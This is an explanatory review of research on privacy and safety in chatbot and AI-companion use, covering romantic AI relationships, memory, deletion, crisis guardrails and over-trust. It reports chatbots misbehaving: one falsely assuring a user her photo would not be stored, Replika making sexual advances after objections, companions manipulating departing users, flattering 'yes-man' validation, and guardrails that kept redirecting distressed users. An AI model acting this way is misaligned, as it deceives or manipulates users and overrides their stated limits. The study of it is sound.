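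Conversations about depression also reveal incidental facts about the user. These disclosures are more worrying than that of the depression itself, because users don't think of themselves as making them. The model's first guess was correct for marital status in 42 percent of conversations, age in 41 percent and occupation in 29 percent. None of these facts identifies anyone alone, but a colleague or relative who read the chat might need only two or three to recognize the writer.

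Participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study who removed their names from their chats had good reason to feel somewhat safer from strangers. One said she shared most of her thoughts "as long as I remove all the [personally identifiable] details". But the company can usually still identify users by the email address or phone number they signed up with.

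## How do privacy concerns change in long relationships with AI companions?

It is easier to stick to a false name when telling a chatbot about one bad week than through a year of nightly conversations with the same companion. Two studies examine privacy over that longer period. Between April and July 2025, for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 adults who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI partner. Eight of them had more than a year's experience of such relationships. The researchers asked each person to describe the beginning, the closest period and the end, and asked those who had never broken up to imagine the end. Azam and colleagues collected 2,909 Reddit posts and grouped the worries in them by when they arise, from signing up to leaving.

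Neither study followed anyone over time. The interviewees relied on memory, and each Reddit post records one moment, so the researchers put the events in the Reddit study in order themselves. Azam and colleagues don't say how many posts fit each of their four patterns, and their keyword search would have skewed such counts anyway. Ma and colleagues also lost several potential interviewees who asked their AI partner whether to take part and then declined.

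### Starting out

Only one of the 17 interviewees had set out to date an AI. Most were curious about the technology or had seen other people's AI relationships on social media, and six began with a task or a game. One woman asked ChatGPT for workout advice, then talked to it about her unhappy marriage, and eventually held a wedding ceremony with it. People revealed little at first, such as one man who gave his first name, his age and perhaps his country.

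On Reddit, privacy worries at this stage mostly concern the data that apps require. Users objected to uploading identity documents, taking selfies for age checks, scanning their faces or linking their email accounts. One resented having to give personal information "just to talk to imaginary characters". Another had been excited to try a new companion but thought it had no need to see their email. Contextual integrity explains this reaction well. People show a passport to a bank without much complaint because the request suits a bank, but it doesn't suit a chat with an AI companion. One user didn't mind, having already submitted an ID "well over a dozen times", and thought once more would change nothing.

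Azam and colleagues call this pattern "disproportionate entry requirements", but some of the complaints came from established users. One, who described themselves as "very addicted", said they would leave if the app asked for ID. An age check puts more pressure on someone like this than on a newcomer, who can easily try a different app.

Companies have good reasons to check ages. The Italian regulator fined Replika's maker partly for not doing so, and one of the women Ma and colleagues interviewed had started her AI relationship as a minor, when the app required no verification. Some interviewees wanted stricter checks but recognized that this would mean collecting everyone's real identity, which many were reluctant to share.

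### Growing closer

All 17 interviewees said they became more open as they grew attached. Thirteen disclosed personal details such as sexual experiences, traumatic memories, medical conditions, money problems and gossip about other people, while four remained more reserved. Some protected themselves by playing an invented character, but several admitted that real details slipped out as their trust grew. One woman concluded that she could not have both privacy and her AI partner, and said, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day."

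To help participants tell the early stage from the intimate one, the interviewers suggested cues, including how sensitive the shared information was. Because participants identified the intimate stage partly by its sensitive disclosures, it is less surprising that all 17 agreed they shared more sensitive information then.

Nine of the interviewees were lonely or lacked emotional support, and having someone to talk to mattered more to them than privacy. Several had come to depend on the chatbot, which made confiding in it feel necessary. Ma and colleagues argue that people at this point no longer decide whether to disclose by weighing risks against benefits, because disclosure has become part of keeping the relationship going. Kwesi and colleagues, by contrast, described a trade-off in which a distressed person chooses relief now over possible harm later.

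The chatbots' replies influenced what people shared. When a chatbot talked about itself, some interviewees felt invited to talk about themselves too. One woman, whose AI partner was on ChatGPT, wanted to send it a photo of herself but told it she was worried about privacy. It replied that she needn't worry because it wouldn't store the photo, although ChatGPT has no control over what OpenAI stores. She then sent a photo of herself in a new dress by the sea.

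Another interviewee stopped sending photos of his face to a Character.AI partner because, he said, the AI "doesn't like it". He quoted it as telling him he couldn't attach a real person, which sounds more like a platform rule than a preference. Ma and colleagues describe such chatbots as having "agency" in privacy decisions, meaning that users experience them that way. They don't report how many interviewees shared more or less because of something the chatbot wrote.

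Some people also protected the chatbot's privacy. The woman who had married ChatGPT posted some of their intimate conversations online, then felt so guilty that she cried and deleted them. When she confessed, the chatbot told her that general updates were fine but some things were "sacred" and should stay between them. In Petronio's terms, she treated the chatbot as a co-owner of the information. One of the companion-app users Chiu and Foote interviewed thought the companion was free to share their conversations with "whatever tech family she feels comfortable with".

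Chiu and Foote call this "simulated co-ownership" because the user acts as if they share a secret with the chatbot, but the chatbot can't take responsibility for keeping it.

### Creators, moderators and strangers

A romance with an AI can involve more people than the user expects. Eight of the 17 people Ma and colleagues interviewed had fallen for characters that other users had made and published. Their creators can change, hide or sell them. One woman lost a partner this way and wrote a farewell story to give the relationship an ending. Another was upset when she saw strangers posting about their happy moments with the character she considered hers. The researchers present no evidence that creators could read other people's chats, so the main risk was losing the character.

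Interviewees worried more about moderators, who enforce a platform's content rules, and five had encountered them. One woman used Kajiwoto, a platform where several people can talk to the same AI in a shared room, and became suspicious of anyone who joined and watched without typing. She also said a moderator had banned her AI partner without her consent. Another interviewee feared that someone would report her for expressing political dissatisfaction.

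The most common fear, shared by 11 interviewees, was that other people, especially friends, family or colleagues, would see their conversations. Seven worried about what the platform did with their data. One man worried about users who had discovered through their companion that they were gay and hadn't told their families. He compared the danger to teenagers' intimate pictures spreading around a school. Chiu and Foote's interviewees felt safe because a companion has no connection to their social circle. The two findings are compatible, because a leak could still expose the chats to people they know.

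As people came to see their chats as intimate, they objected more strongly to the company's access. In the second pattern Azam and colleagues found, users treated the conversations as something like a diary. One compared stored memories to having surveillance at home while talking to friends. Another deleted a paid account because they understood a new policy to let the company train on role-play chats, and protested, "that's MY story".

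The third pattern was a general sense of being watched, often caused by signals that users couldn't interpret. One user couldn't tell whether a shield icon meant the app would keep their chats out of training, because the icon didn't match the explanation in the privacy notice. Another found it "scary" that the chatbot guessed they were in Germany, although websites can routinely estimate a visitor's country from their network address. In the interview study, one woman uninstalled an app after reading in an online community that it could turn on users' cameras. She had not confirmed this, and neither study tested what the apps did.

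In a long relationship, a company can also change its policy after the user has become attached. Zhan and colleagues found that several of the six romantic platforms they studied treat continued use as consent to new terms. Grok's terms let the company announce a change only by updating the date at the top of the document. Only Grok keeps old versions of its terms online, so users of the other five can't easily check what they originally agreed to. Two of the Chinese apps, Xingye and Zhumengdao, promise to notify users of major changes.

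### Hiding the relationship from a human partner

Five of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed also had a human partner. The woman who had married ChatGPT avoided wearing her engraved wedding ring when her husband was home, because he would ask about it. Others told their partners. One man's girlfriend was jealous when he spent Valentine's Day with his AI girlfriend, and the couple agreed that he could continue the relationship but not buy the AI gifts or take it on dates. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), another interview study, a participant whose husband had asked them to end the AI relationship told him they loved the companion.

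People also hide these relationships from friends and family. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports that users feared being called "delusional" or emotionally deficient. Secrecy protects them from judgment, but it also gives them more to keep private, since the existence of the chats may now be as embarrassing as their contents.

The largest survey on the subject, *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, which works to strengthen family and religion, published it with the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life. The report calls relationships with AI "counterfeit". Public bodies in Spain and the European Union, which have a less obvious stake in the findings, funded the interview study by Ma and colleagues.

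In the survey, 15 percent said they often chatted with a romantic AI companion. Among people who often did so or often role-played with one, 30 percent said their human partner knew nothing about it, 11 percent said their partner was somewhat aware, and 14 percent said their partner was mostly aware. Those whose partner knew nothing made up between 4 and 5 percent of all the partnered young adults surveyed. Willoughby and colleagues combine the three groups and conclude that about half of regular users hide their use or only partly disclose it. This makes secrecy look more widespread than the 30 percent figure does.

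Among regular users who had not fully told their partner, 52 percent thought the partner would disapprove of the full extent of their use, and 34 percent thought telling them would harm the relationship. Half of all regular users expected a positive reaction. These figures describe different groups, and people who expect approval are probably more likely to have told their partner already, so the wish for secrecy need not contradict that optimism, although the report treats it as a contradiction.

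The survey's numbers are rough. The respondents came from an online panel, and 15 percent described themselves as mostly or completely homosexual, well above most national estimates, so the sample may be unusual or some people may have answered carelessly. The share of regular users who find it easier to discuss their feelings with the AI than with people is 68 percent in the report's summary but 88 percent in its main text. The survey is better evidence that many people keep these relationships secret than of how many do. It also found that people who used companions heavily had less stable relationships, but the report acknowledges that the data don't show which caused the other.

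For 42 percent of regular users, hiding an AI companion from their partner took little or no effort. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that partners rarely check companion apps, but that may be changing. Haupt (2026) reports in *The New Relationship Minefield* that people are reading their partners' AI chat histories and discovering painful secrets.

### Memory as the basis of the bond

Memory makes a companion feel like someone who knows the user. Chiu and Foote found that people saw their conversations as the foundation of the relationship, and several worried more about the company losing their data than about it collecting too much. One feared losing the conversations, explaining, "I really like [AI name] and enjoy our conversations."

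Users have sometimes lost the history they built up with an AI companion. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), a study of Replika's Reddit community, found 866 records about broken continuity, in which the word "reset" appeared 315 times. System faults erased what the chatbot had learned, sometimes after months or years of conversation. The community grieved after a December 2020 update wiped users' shared history with their companions. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, the researcher Banks collected responses from 58 users. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reports that they often described the loss as a death and tried to recreate the companion on another platform.

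A chatbot that remembers can also be intrusive. Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users for *Before Bringing It Up* about times when a companion or assistant had remembered, forgotten or unexpectedly mentioned something about them. One woman liked being asked whether a batch of jasmine she had made had dried, because it continued something they had done together. But two days after she had been in a low mood, the chatbot asked if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke. Another participant's chatbot kept returning to a painful experience even when the participant tried to change the subject. A third said an assistant had put their academic details into a document about someone else, where anyone who read it could have seen them.

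Some of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed had similar worries. One man said it would be scary if his companion suddenly called him by his real name. Another disliked being unable to erase particular memories.

In the strongest example from the Reddit posts, a user discovered that their companion had saved details about their social anxiety and a traumatic experience that had left them unable to have a relationship with a man. They told the companion that it would be better to delete everything and start again, but "he didn't show much empathy", and they deleted the account. Seeing the details in the companion's memory distressed the user, who did not mention any outsider reading them.

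Some users fear losing their history with an AI companion and others want it erased, but both groups lack control over a record that the company holds. An update that wipes the companion's memory can fail both, because users lose the relationship while their old conversations may remain on the company's servers. Keeping less data would help users who want their history erased but hurt those who fear losing it, unless they could save their own copy first.

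Many users save copies of their chats with AI companions. In the romance study, 11 of the 17 participants emphasized preserving the memory of the relationship, and many saved screenshots or exported their chats. Of the 14 platforms they used, five had an archive in the app and four allowed a full export. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes a user who moved old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) saved personality descriptions and memory files to rebuild a companion elsewhere. One said, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid."

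Other users don't consider a copy of their companion enough. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied people who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o and saw their companion's identity as inseparable from that model.

Copying chats creates privacy risks that these users seldom mention. A relative can find a transcript saved on a phone or laptop. Moving a companion to another service gives a second company the history, and the first may still have it. One man in the romance study moved his partner to a new platform and deliberately left everything on the old one, because "that body is still part of her in a way".

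### Leaving and deleting

Seven of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed had been through a breakup with an AI partner. One ended the relationship when she started seeing a person. Others lost a partner because a creator withdrew it or the company changed the model or its rules. After a human breakup, people often delete accounts and shared material because they fear what an ex might do with it. The AI users felt less need to do this. One man was confident that his AI partner would never use what he had revealed for its own purposes. He was probably right about the chatbot, but the company keeps the record after the romance ends and might use it.

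Breakups with AI companions aren't always final, which gives people another reason to keep the chats. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI when they were 18 to 25. After the relationship ended, participants often went back to the companion or came to see the relationship differently, and some compared it to a drug they couldn't quit.

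People who do want to leave a companion completely often doubt that they can, which is the fourth pattern in the Reddit study. One user had cleared a chat, archived it and switched off the companion's unprompted messages, yet still got a notification most days as the bot tried to start a new conversation. In the romance study, a man who used Nomi said the only real way to delete his chat history was to delete the character, which would also end the relationship. A woman who had deleted her account on another app kept getting promotional texts from it.

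Not all of these experiences prove that deletion failed. A notification from a cleared chat shows that the character is still active, but the company may well have erased the old messages. The promotional texts are stronger evidence, because the company or its marketing service must have kept the woman's phone number, but they don't show that it kept her conversations.

The platforms' policies partly justify users' doubts about deletion. Among the romantic platforms that Zhan and colleagues examined, Grok puts deletion requests in a queue, and Maoxiang and Zhumengdao cite laws that require them to keep certain logs. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees assumed that any delete button would only hide the chat from the user while the company kept its copy. That is too pessimistic as a general rule but a reasonable guess about the first days or weeks after a request.

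*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that some women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health believed that typing "Delete" into the conversation would remove their data. Some chatbots can delete a saved memory when asked, but users usually have to delete the conversation itself in the app's settings or ask the company to do it.

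## How do users react when a chatbot refuses, redirects or reports a sensitive conversation?

When a user mentions suicide, abuse or sex, a guardrail may make the chatbot refuse to discuss the subject, redirect the user or pass the conversation to staff.

Developers build guardrails into the model by training it to avoid some replies, such as instructions for self-harm, and to recommend help. Apps can also use a separate program, called a classifier, to scan the conversation as it happens. If the classifier detects certain subjects, the app adds its own message, such as a box with a helpline number. Anthropic describes the classifier it uses for Claude as a small AI model that scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts. It also picks up fiction about suicide, so a novelist may see the same box as someone in danger.

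The main general assistants all direct users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to help. ChatGPT shows a small message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in". According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, something the user typed or a page they opened in Atlas, the company's web browser, can trigger the message. Google's *An update on our mental health work* announced a one-touch link from Gemini to crisis hotlines. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reported the change alongside lawsuits accusing Google and OpenAI of designing chatbots that lead users to self-harm. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes helplines and a "digital safety plan", a short personal plan for getting through suicidal moments. Meta told Education Week (2025) that it trains its chatbots not to have age-inappropriate discussions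 of suicide with teenagers and to direct them to support.

These messages don't send the conversation anywhere. OpenAI does not share chats with crisis lines, and crisis counselors can't see a caller's account. But crisis lines have their own exceptions to confidentiality, and some may involve emergency services if a caller is in immediate danger.

Other guardrails change the conversation itself. ChatGPT should refuse to give instructions for suicide, and on teenagers' accounts it also refuses explicit sexual role-play. It refused such role-play when Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested it for *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route some conversations showing acute distress to a slower reasoning model, so the tone could change partway through a chat.

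### When the company tells someone else

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of when it involves other people. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context and decide what to do. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI commits to notifying the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Its criteria are flexible because someone planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the time in a chat.

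OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from threats to others. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Its April 2026 statement still mentions the police only for threats to others. For self-harm, OpenAI has built alerts to people the user knows.

| Who may hear from OpenAI | What prompts it | What has to be in place first |
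|---|---|---|
| A trusted contact | Reviewers see a serious risk of suicide | An adult user has named the person, who has accepted |
| A parent | Signs of acute distress, including suicide, self-harm and, since August 2026, eating disorders | The parent's and teenager's accounts are linked |
| The police | Reviewers see an imminent, credible risk to others | Nothing |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the company alerts a user's trusted contact. When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person themselves. A small team then reviews the chat, ideally within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message that includes none of the chat. On its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that no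 conversation goes to this review unless the user has seen the warning. The company's statement on violence contains no such promise.

The contact learns that the user discussed suicide, which may be what the user was hiding. But the user chose both the recipient and the circumstances, so the alert fits contextual integrity better than most of what happens to chats. The weakness is that users have to arrange the alert in advance, and the contact has a week to accept. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, found the setting difficult to locate and likely to be a challenge for someone already in crisis.

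No parent received an alert in Common Sense Media's tests. Its testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents and played four characters who spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others for longer.

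Accounts that the testers used for weeks produced four alerts. Two came within an hour, one took three hours and one took three days. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gave the result for the later test account, which makes the system look worse than it was. Only 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, and an alert for each of those would be too many. The lack of alerts during the hour-long conversations is more worrying, although the testers don't say for how many of those accounts OpenAI's three-hour delay could explain it.

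### Rejection, self-censorship and relief

*It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) is an early account of how users experience these limits. The researchers interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 60, in eight countries, who used generative chatbots for their mental health. Most used Pi, a conversational assistant from Inflection, and several used ChatGPT. Participants described the chatbot as an "emotional sanctuary", and a majority said that guardrails had disrupted that sanctuary.

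Some users found the interruption merely awkward, but others felt rejected when they most needed somebody. An 18-year-old said that when you show strong emotion and the chatbot rejects you, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". A chatbot kept advising a 24-year-old woman with depression to see a professional, even after she explained that she had called a crisis line and it hadn't helped. She argued with the chatbot until she got some sympathy, and said she had just wanted "acceptance and warm hug".

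A 25-year-old man saw the system flag one of his messages, couldn't work out why, and began avoiding whatever he thought might set it off, because "it almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". He was hiding his feelings from the chatbot itself, not from the company or his family. Hiding them also makes the guardrail less useful, since a classifier can't detect distress that users have learned to leave out of their messages.

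Other users welcomed being sent to a person. A 44-year-old woman who credited Pi with getting her through a series of losses said it encouraged her to talk to her therapist "if things got too dark". She already had a therapist, so the advice was easy to follow, whereas the woman who had tried the crisis line got much the same advice but had nowhere new to go. Overall, participants asked for guardrails to be improved rather than removed.

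The study shows how a badly timed redirection can feel, but doesn't measure how common the experience is. Most participants said chatbots had helped them, so the complaints came from people who generally liked the product. Companies have since rewritten their crisis responses, and in July mental health experts told NPR (2026) that general-purpose chatbots had become much safer over the past year.

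In Rainie and Husser's Elon survey, 17 percent of respondents said they often or sometimes felt judged after using AI, and 4 percent said it at times hurt their feelings. The pollsters didn't ask why, and a refusal is only one possible cause.

### When the user turns down the helpline

In 2026, chatbots would differ widely in how they responded to the woman who argued with hers in 2024. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but the law doesn't cover what should happen if the user declines. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation in 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots.

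In each conversation, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, saying, for example, "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user kept declining, up to ten times, until the chatbot stopped recommending help. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

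Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it as soon as the user refused, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals. Newer versions stopped sooner than older ones in all five pairs compared.

A chatbot that stops giving out a helpline number may still ask about the user's safety. The four Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply after a refusal. Once the subject had changed, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent at recommending help, asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also persistent, asked in 90.7 percent.

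This distinction may explain an apparent conflict with an earlier test, in which Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude "holds firm" when users in crisis push back. The testers there used the Claude app, which can show a banner regardless of what the model writes. Nepal and colleagues used the models directly, without the companies' instructions or the app's extra safety features. They also counted only recommendations of outside help as persistence.

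The chatbots that gave up soonest tended to present themselves as the user's support. One Claude model replied to a first refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Across the 17 chatbots, the correlation between persistence and this kind of reply was −0.80, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. People who felt rejected by the earlier chatbots might well prefer such a reply. Suicide prevention training, by contrast, teaches laypeople to connect the person to help rather than become their main source of it.

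Only 173 of the chatbots' 8,818 replies urging outside help (2 percent) took the middle course of asking about obstacles such as cost, fear or a bad experience. The researchers don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be. Their simulated users had no history and gave the same refusals every time, so the study can't show which response would persuade a real person to call.

### Confidentiality or rescue

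One respondent to the Elon survey described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Most users who praise chatbots mention only the lack of judgment. This respondent also valued that nobody would intervene, and an alert would change that.

The case for alerts rests mainly on people who died after telling a chatbot what they had told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months after her death, her friend found almost 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it's unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening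 up to people.

Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, but other families have. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam died in April 2025. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, their complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him instructions and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but the company did not intervene. If that's right, the company could already detect the danger but lacked a way to act on it. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025.

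The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide, according to WZID's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with her, so no court has ruled on whether the chatbot caused his death. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, describes such crises as rare but severe. News reports can't establish how many of the people involved would have been in danger anyway.

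The argument against alerts is that people will stop confiding in chatbots. The closest evidence comes from therapy. *It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide* (Blanchard and Farber, 2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization, and nearly half said they would be more honest if that threat were reduced or controlled. The respondent with bipolar disorder in the Elon survey gave the same reason for confiding in a chatbot instead of a therapist. These people had already decided to hide something, so neither source shows how many others would.

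Rottenberg's story can support arguments both for and against chatbots alerting others. A friend or parent might have reached her in time if ChatGPT had alerted them. But she didn't tell her therapist, whose job was to act, and she might not have told ChatGPT either if she had expected it to alert her family.

Therapists have long faced this conflict. In the United States, the law on threats to others largely goes back to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision by California's supreme court that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. Many states now require a warning or other protection, while some only permit it. Therapists may also break confidentiality to protect patients who are a danger to themselves, but they don't normally call the police when a patient mentions suicide. They usually ask how specific the thoughts are, make a safety plan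 with the patient and try to get the patient's agreement to involve a relative. They reserve hospitalization for serious and immediate danger. Therapists also explain these exceptions at the start of treatment, so patients know them before they confide.

OpenAI's policy is broadly similar to a therapist's. It involves the police for threats to others and, for suicide risk, a contact the user has chosen. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, while a reviewer reads a transcript by a stranger who might be writing fiction, exaggerating or describing a friend. Therapists also explain the exceptions in the first session, whereas few users will have read the help page that explains OpenAI's.

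Another reason to prefer mild interventions is that very few of the people who show suicidal intent in a chat are likely to die by suicide that week. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at the world's average rate of about nine per 100,000 a year, about 1,400 would die each week. Even if all of them had shown such signs that week, there would be more than 800 others for each person who died. ChatGPT's users don't match the world's population, and many of those others need help too. Still, at those odds, a message asking a friend to check in makes sense, while a police visit would often do harm without helping.

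Helpline messages, by contrast, are harmless but easy to ignore. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line information while searching online about suicide went on to call. Programs that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but, on average, have not changed behavior. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die has to reach a person trained in assessing suicide risk.

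An alert can also reach an abusive parent. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers, a 14-year-old who lives with her abusive father, tells ChatGPT that her father will kill her if it contacts him. A therapist who heard this from a real child would have to report the suspected abuse to the authorities, not to the father. According to OpenAI's published description, alerts go to whichever parent has linked an account, and none of the listed triggers covers a user who reports being abused.

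Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described people as "incensed" when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned chats and might refer threats against others to the police. Angry posts are weak evidence of what most users think, and even weaker evidence of whether they confide less. A better test would compare what people disclose before and after they learn that chats can be reported.

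### When the limits change overnight

A guardrail is more disruptive when a company adds it to an existing relationship, as Replika's users found in February 2023. Around the time of the Italian regulator's order, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play, and companions that users had treated as lovers began deflecting sexual messages. Luka restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before the change.

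De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied this episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). The company had restricted a feature, but users experienced the change as a partner suddenly going cold. Many felt that their companion was no longer the same individual, and the more they felt this, the more they mourned and the less they valued the "new" companion. Experiments in the same paper supported the explanation that the perceived change in identity led to these reactions. Vecchione and colleagues summarize the work as showing that the update led to grief-like responses and lower well-being.

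Some ChatGPT users had a similar experience. OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o in August 2025, brought it back for paying users within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. One man in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had spent months building a romantic companion on it and said the withdrawal had "lobotomized" her. He had been able to talk to her about anything, but she began replying, "Well, we can't talk about that right now." He moved her to another service but described the result as "a xerox of a Xerox".

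It is hard to tell how much of his complaint is about the new model's different manner and how much is about its stricter limits on what it would discuss. He is also only one user, and an unusually attached one. But his case helps explain why the same refusal can bother one user and devastate another. Someone new to a chatbot learns from a refusal what it won't do, while in a long relationship the refusal contradicts months of earlier replies, and the user may take it personally.

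### When the chatbot ignores the user's limits

Replika's users have also complained that the chatbot has too few limits. In *AI-Induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched 35,105 negative reviews of the app on the Google Play store and found 800 that described unwanted sexual behavior by the chatbot. Reviewers said it made uninvited advances and continued after they objected. They described discomfort, disappointment and a sense that the chatbot had violated their privacy, particularly when they had wanted a friend or something like a therapist.

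The 800 reviews make up 2.3 percent of the negative reviews but, like the Reddit posts about privacy, they can't show how common the experience is among users. The researchers also had only the reviewers' accounts, so they couldn't check what had come before an advance. Still, the reviews are good evidence that the problem was more than a few isolated malfunctions.

Together with the protests of 2023, they also show why a single rule for everybody works badly. Some customers wanted erotic role-play and grieved when it stopped, while others couldn't get the chatbot to leave them alone. A company can satisfy both groups only if sexual content stays off until an adult user asks for it and the chatbot drops the subject when the user says no.

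People who use general assistants also struggle to make a chatbot stop, even when the subject isn't sex. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants objected that each reply ended with another question. One told the chatbot to stop asking, and it still replied, saying that it wouldn't bother them. Another complained that the conversation "shouldn't just be endless", because that doesn't help someone who wants to move forward. Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies build guardrails for moments of crisis and neglect the months of growing reliance beforehand. One participant had started moving away from character chatbots after learning how they manipulate users who try to say goodbye.

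## Do users trust what chatbots tell them too much?

Most conversations never trigger a guardrail, and users decide for themselves whether to follow the chatbot's advice. For example, a woman who asks whether she should apologize to her sister over-trusts the chatbot if she relies on the answer more than its quality warrants. Researchers can easily ask people how much they trust a chatbot, but finding out whether they trust it too much is much harder.

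### What a trust score leaves out

Suppose a chatbot gives good advice 90 percent of the time on everyday worries, such as a curt email from a boss, but only 60 percent of the time in a crisis. A man who expects good advice 80 percent of the time, whatever he asks, trusts it too little with everyday worries and too much in a crisis.

| Invented example | Chatbot is right | User expects | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
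| Everyday worries | 90% | 80% | Trusts it 10 points too little |
| Crises | 60% | 80% | Trusts it 20 points too much |

Suppose a man expects a chatbot to be right 80 percent of the time, whatever he asks. In fact, it is right 90 percent of the time about everyday worries and 60 percent of the time about crises. If two-thirds of his questions are about everyday worries, its average accuracy is 80 percent. A researcher who compared his trust with that average would find that they match, even though he trusts the chatbot too little on everyday worries and too much in a crisis. If only one question in 20 concerns a crisis, the average rises to 88.5 percent and he looks too cautious. He would still trust the chatbot too much in a crisis, when bad advice could hurt him most.

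Real surveys provide less information than this example. People choose answers such as "quite a lot", which don't translate into a percentage, and nobody knows how often the chatbot gave them good advice. Much personal advice can't be judged right or wrong even years later. For example, a woman who leaves her husband on a chatbot's advice never learns how staying would have turned out.

Experiments can avoid part of this problem. If researchers make a chatbot more agreeable without improving its advice, and people then trust it more, something other than the quality of the advice caused the increase.

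### What users say about the advice

In the Elon survey, 46 percent of people who use AI for social or emotional purposes had complete or quite a lot of trust in its information and advice. Rainie and Husser also report that 71 percent agreed that AI gave them good advice. So at least 25 percent thought the advice was good without having that much trust in it, which is a sensible attitude toward an adviser that is usually right but can be badly wrong.

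Thirty-five percent of users said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and 15 percent said it at times made them feel less in touch with reality. That 15 percent amounts to about 4 percent of all internet-using adults. The question didn't measure how serious the feeling was, so someone who lost track of an evening and someone who developed a delusion could both have said yes.

The 35 percent figure is a poor measure of over-trust, because people who notice a chatbot's flattery are probably better at discounting it. The other 65 percent include both people whose chatbot doesn't flatter them and people who haven't noticed that it does. Vecchione and colleagues cite research in which people were much worse at recognizing an AI's bias when it favored their own views.

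Users also differ on whether validation from a chatbot is a benefit or a danger. One Elon respondent, who argues with a boyfriend about how often to have sex, writes to ChatGPT about it instead of telling friends and likes that it "validates my feelings with reasoning". Another called AI dangerous because it "validates almost every feeling or idea". Twenty percent of those surveyed had asked AI whether they were using AI in a healthy or dependent way, and a chatbot that tends to agree with people is not a reliable source for the answer.

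Several of the 18 people in the study by Vecchione and colleagues called their chatbot a "yes-man" and its flattery "glazing", and many had written instructions telling it to stop. Recognizing the flattery didn't make them immune to it. One woman said that after months of use, she felt the chatbot would tell her she was right whatever she said. She thought she could easily have been "sucked into some of that" if she had been in a worse state.

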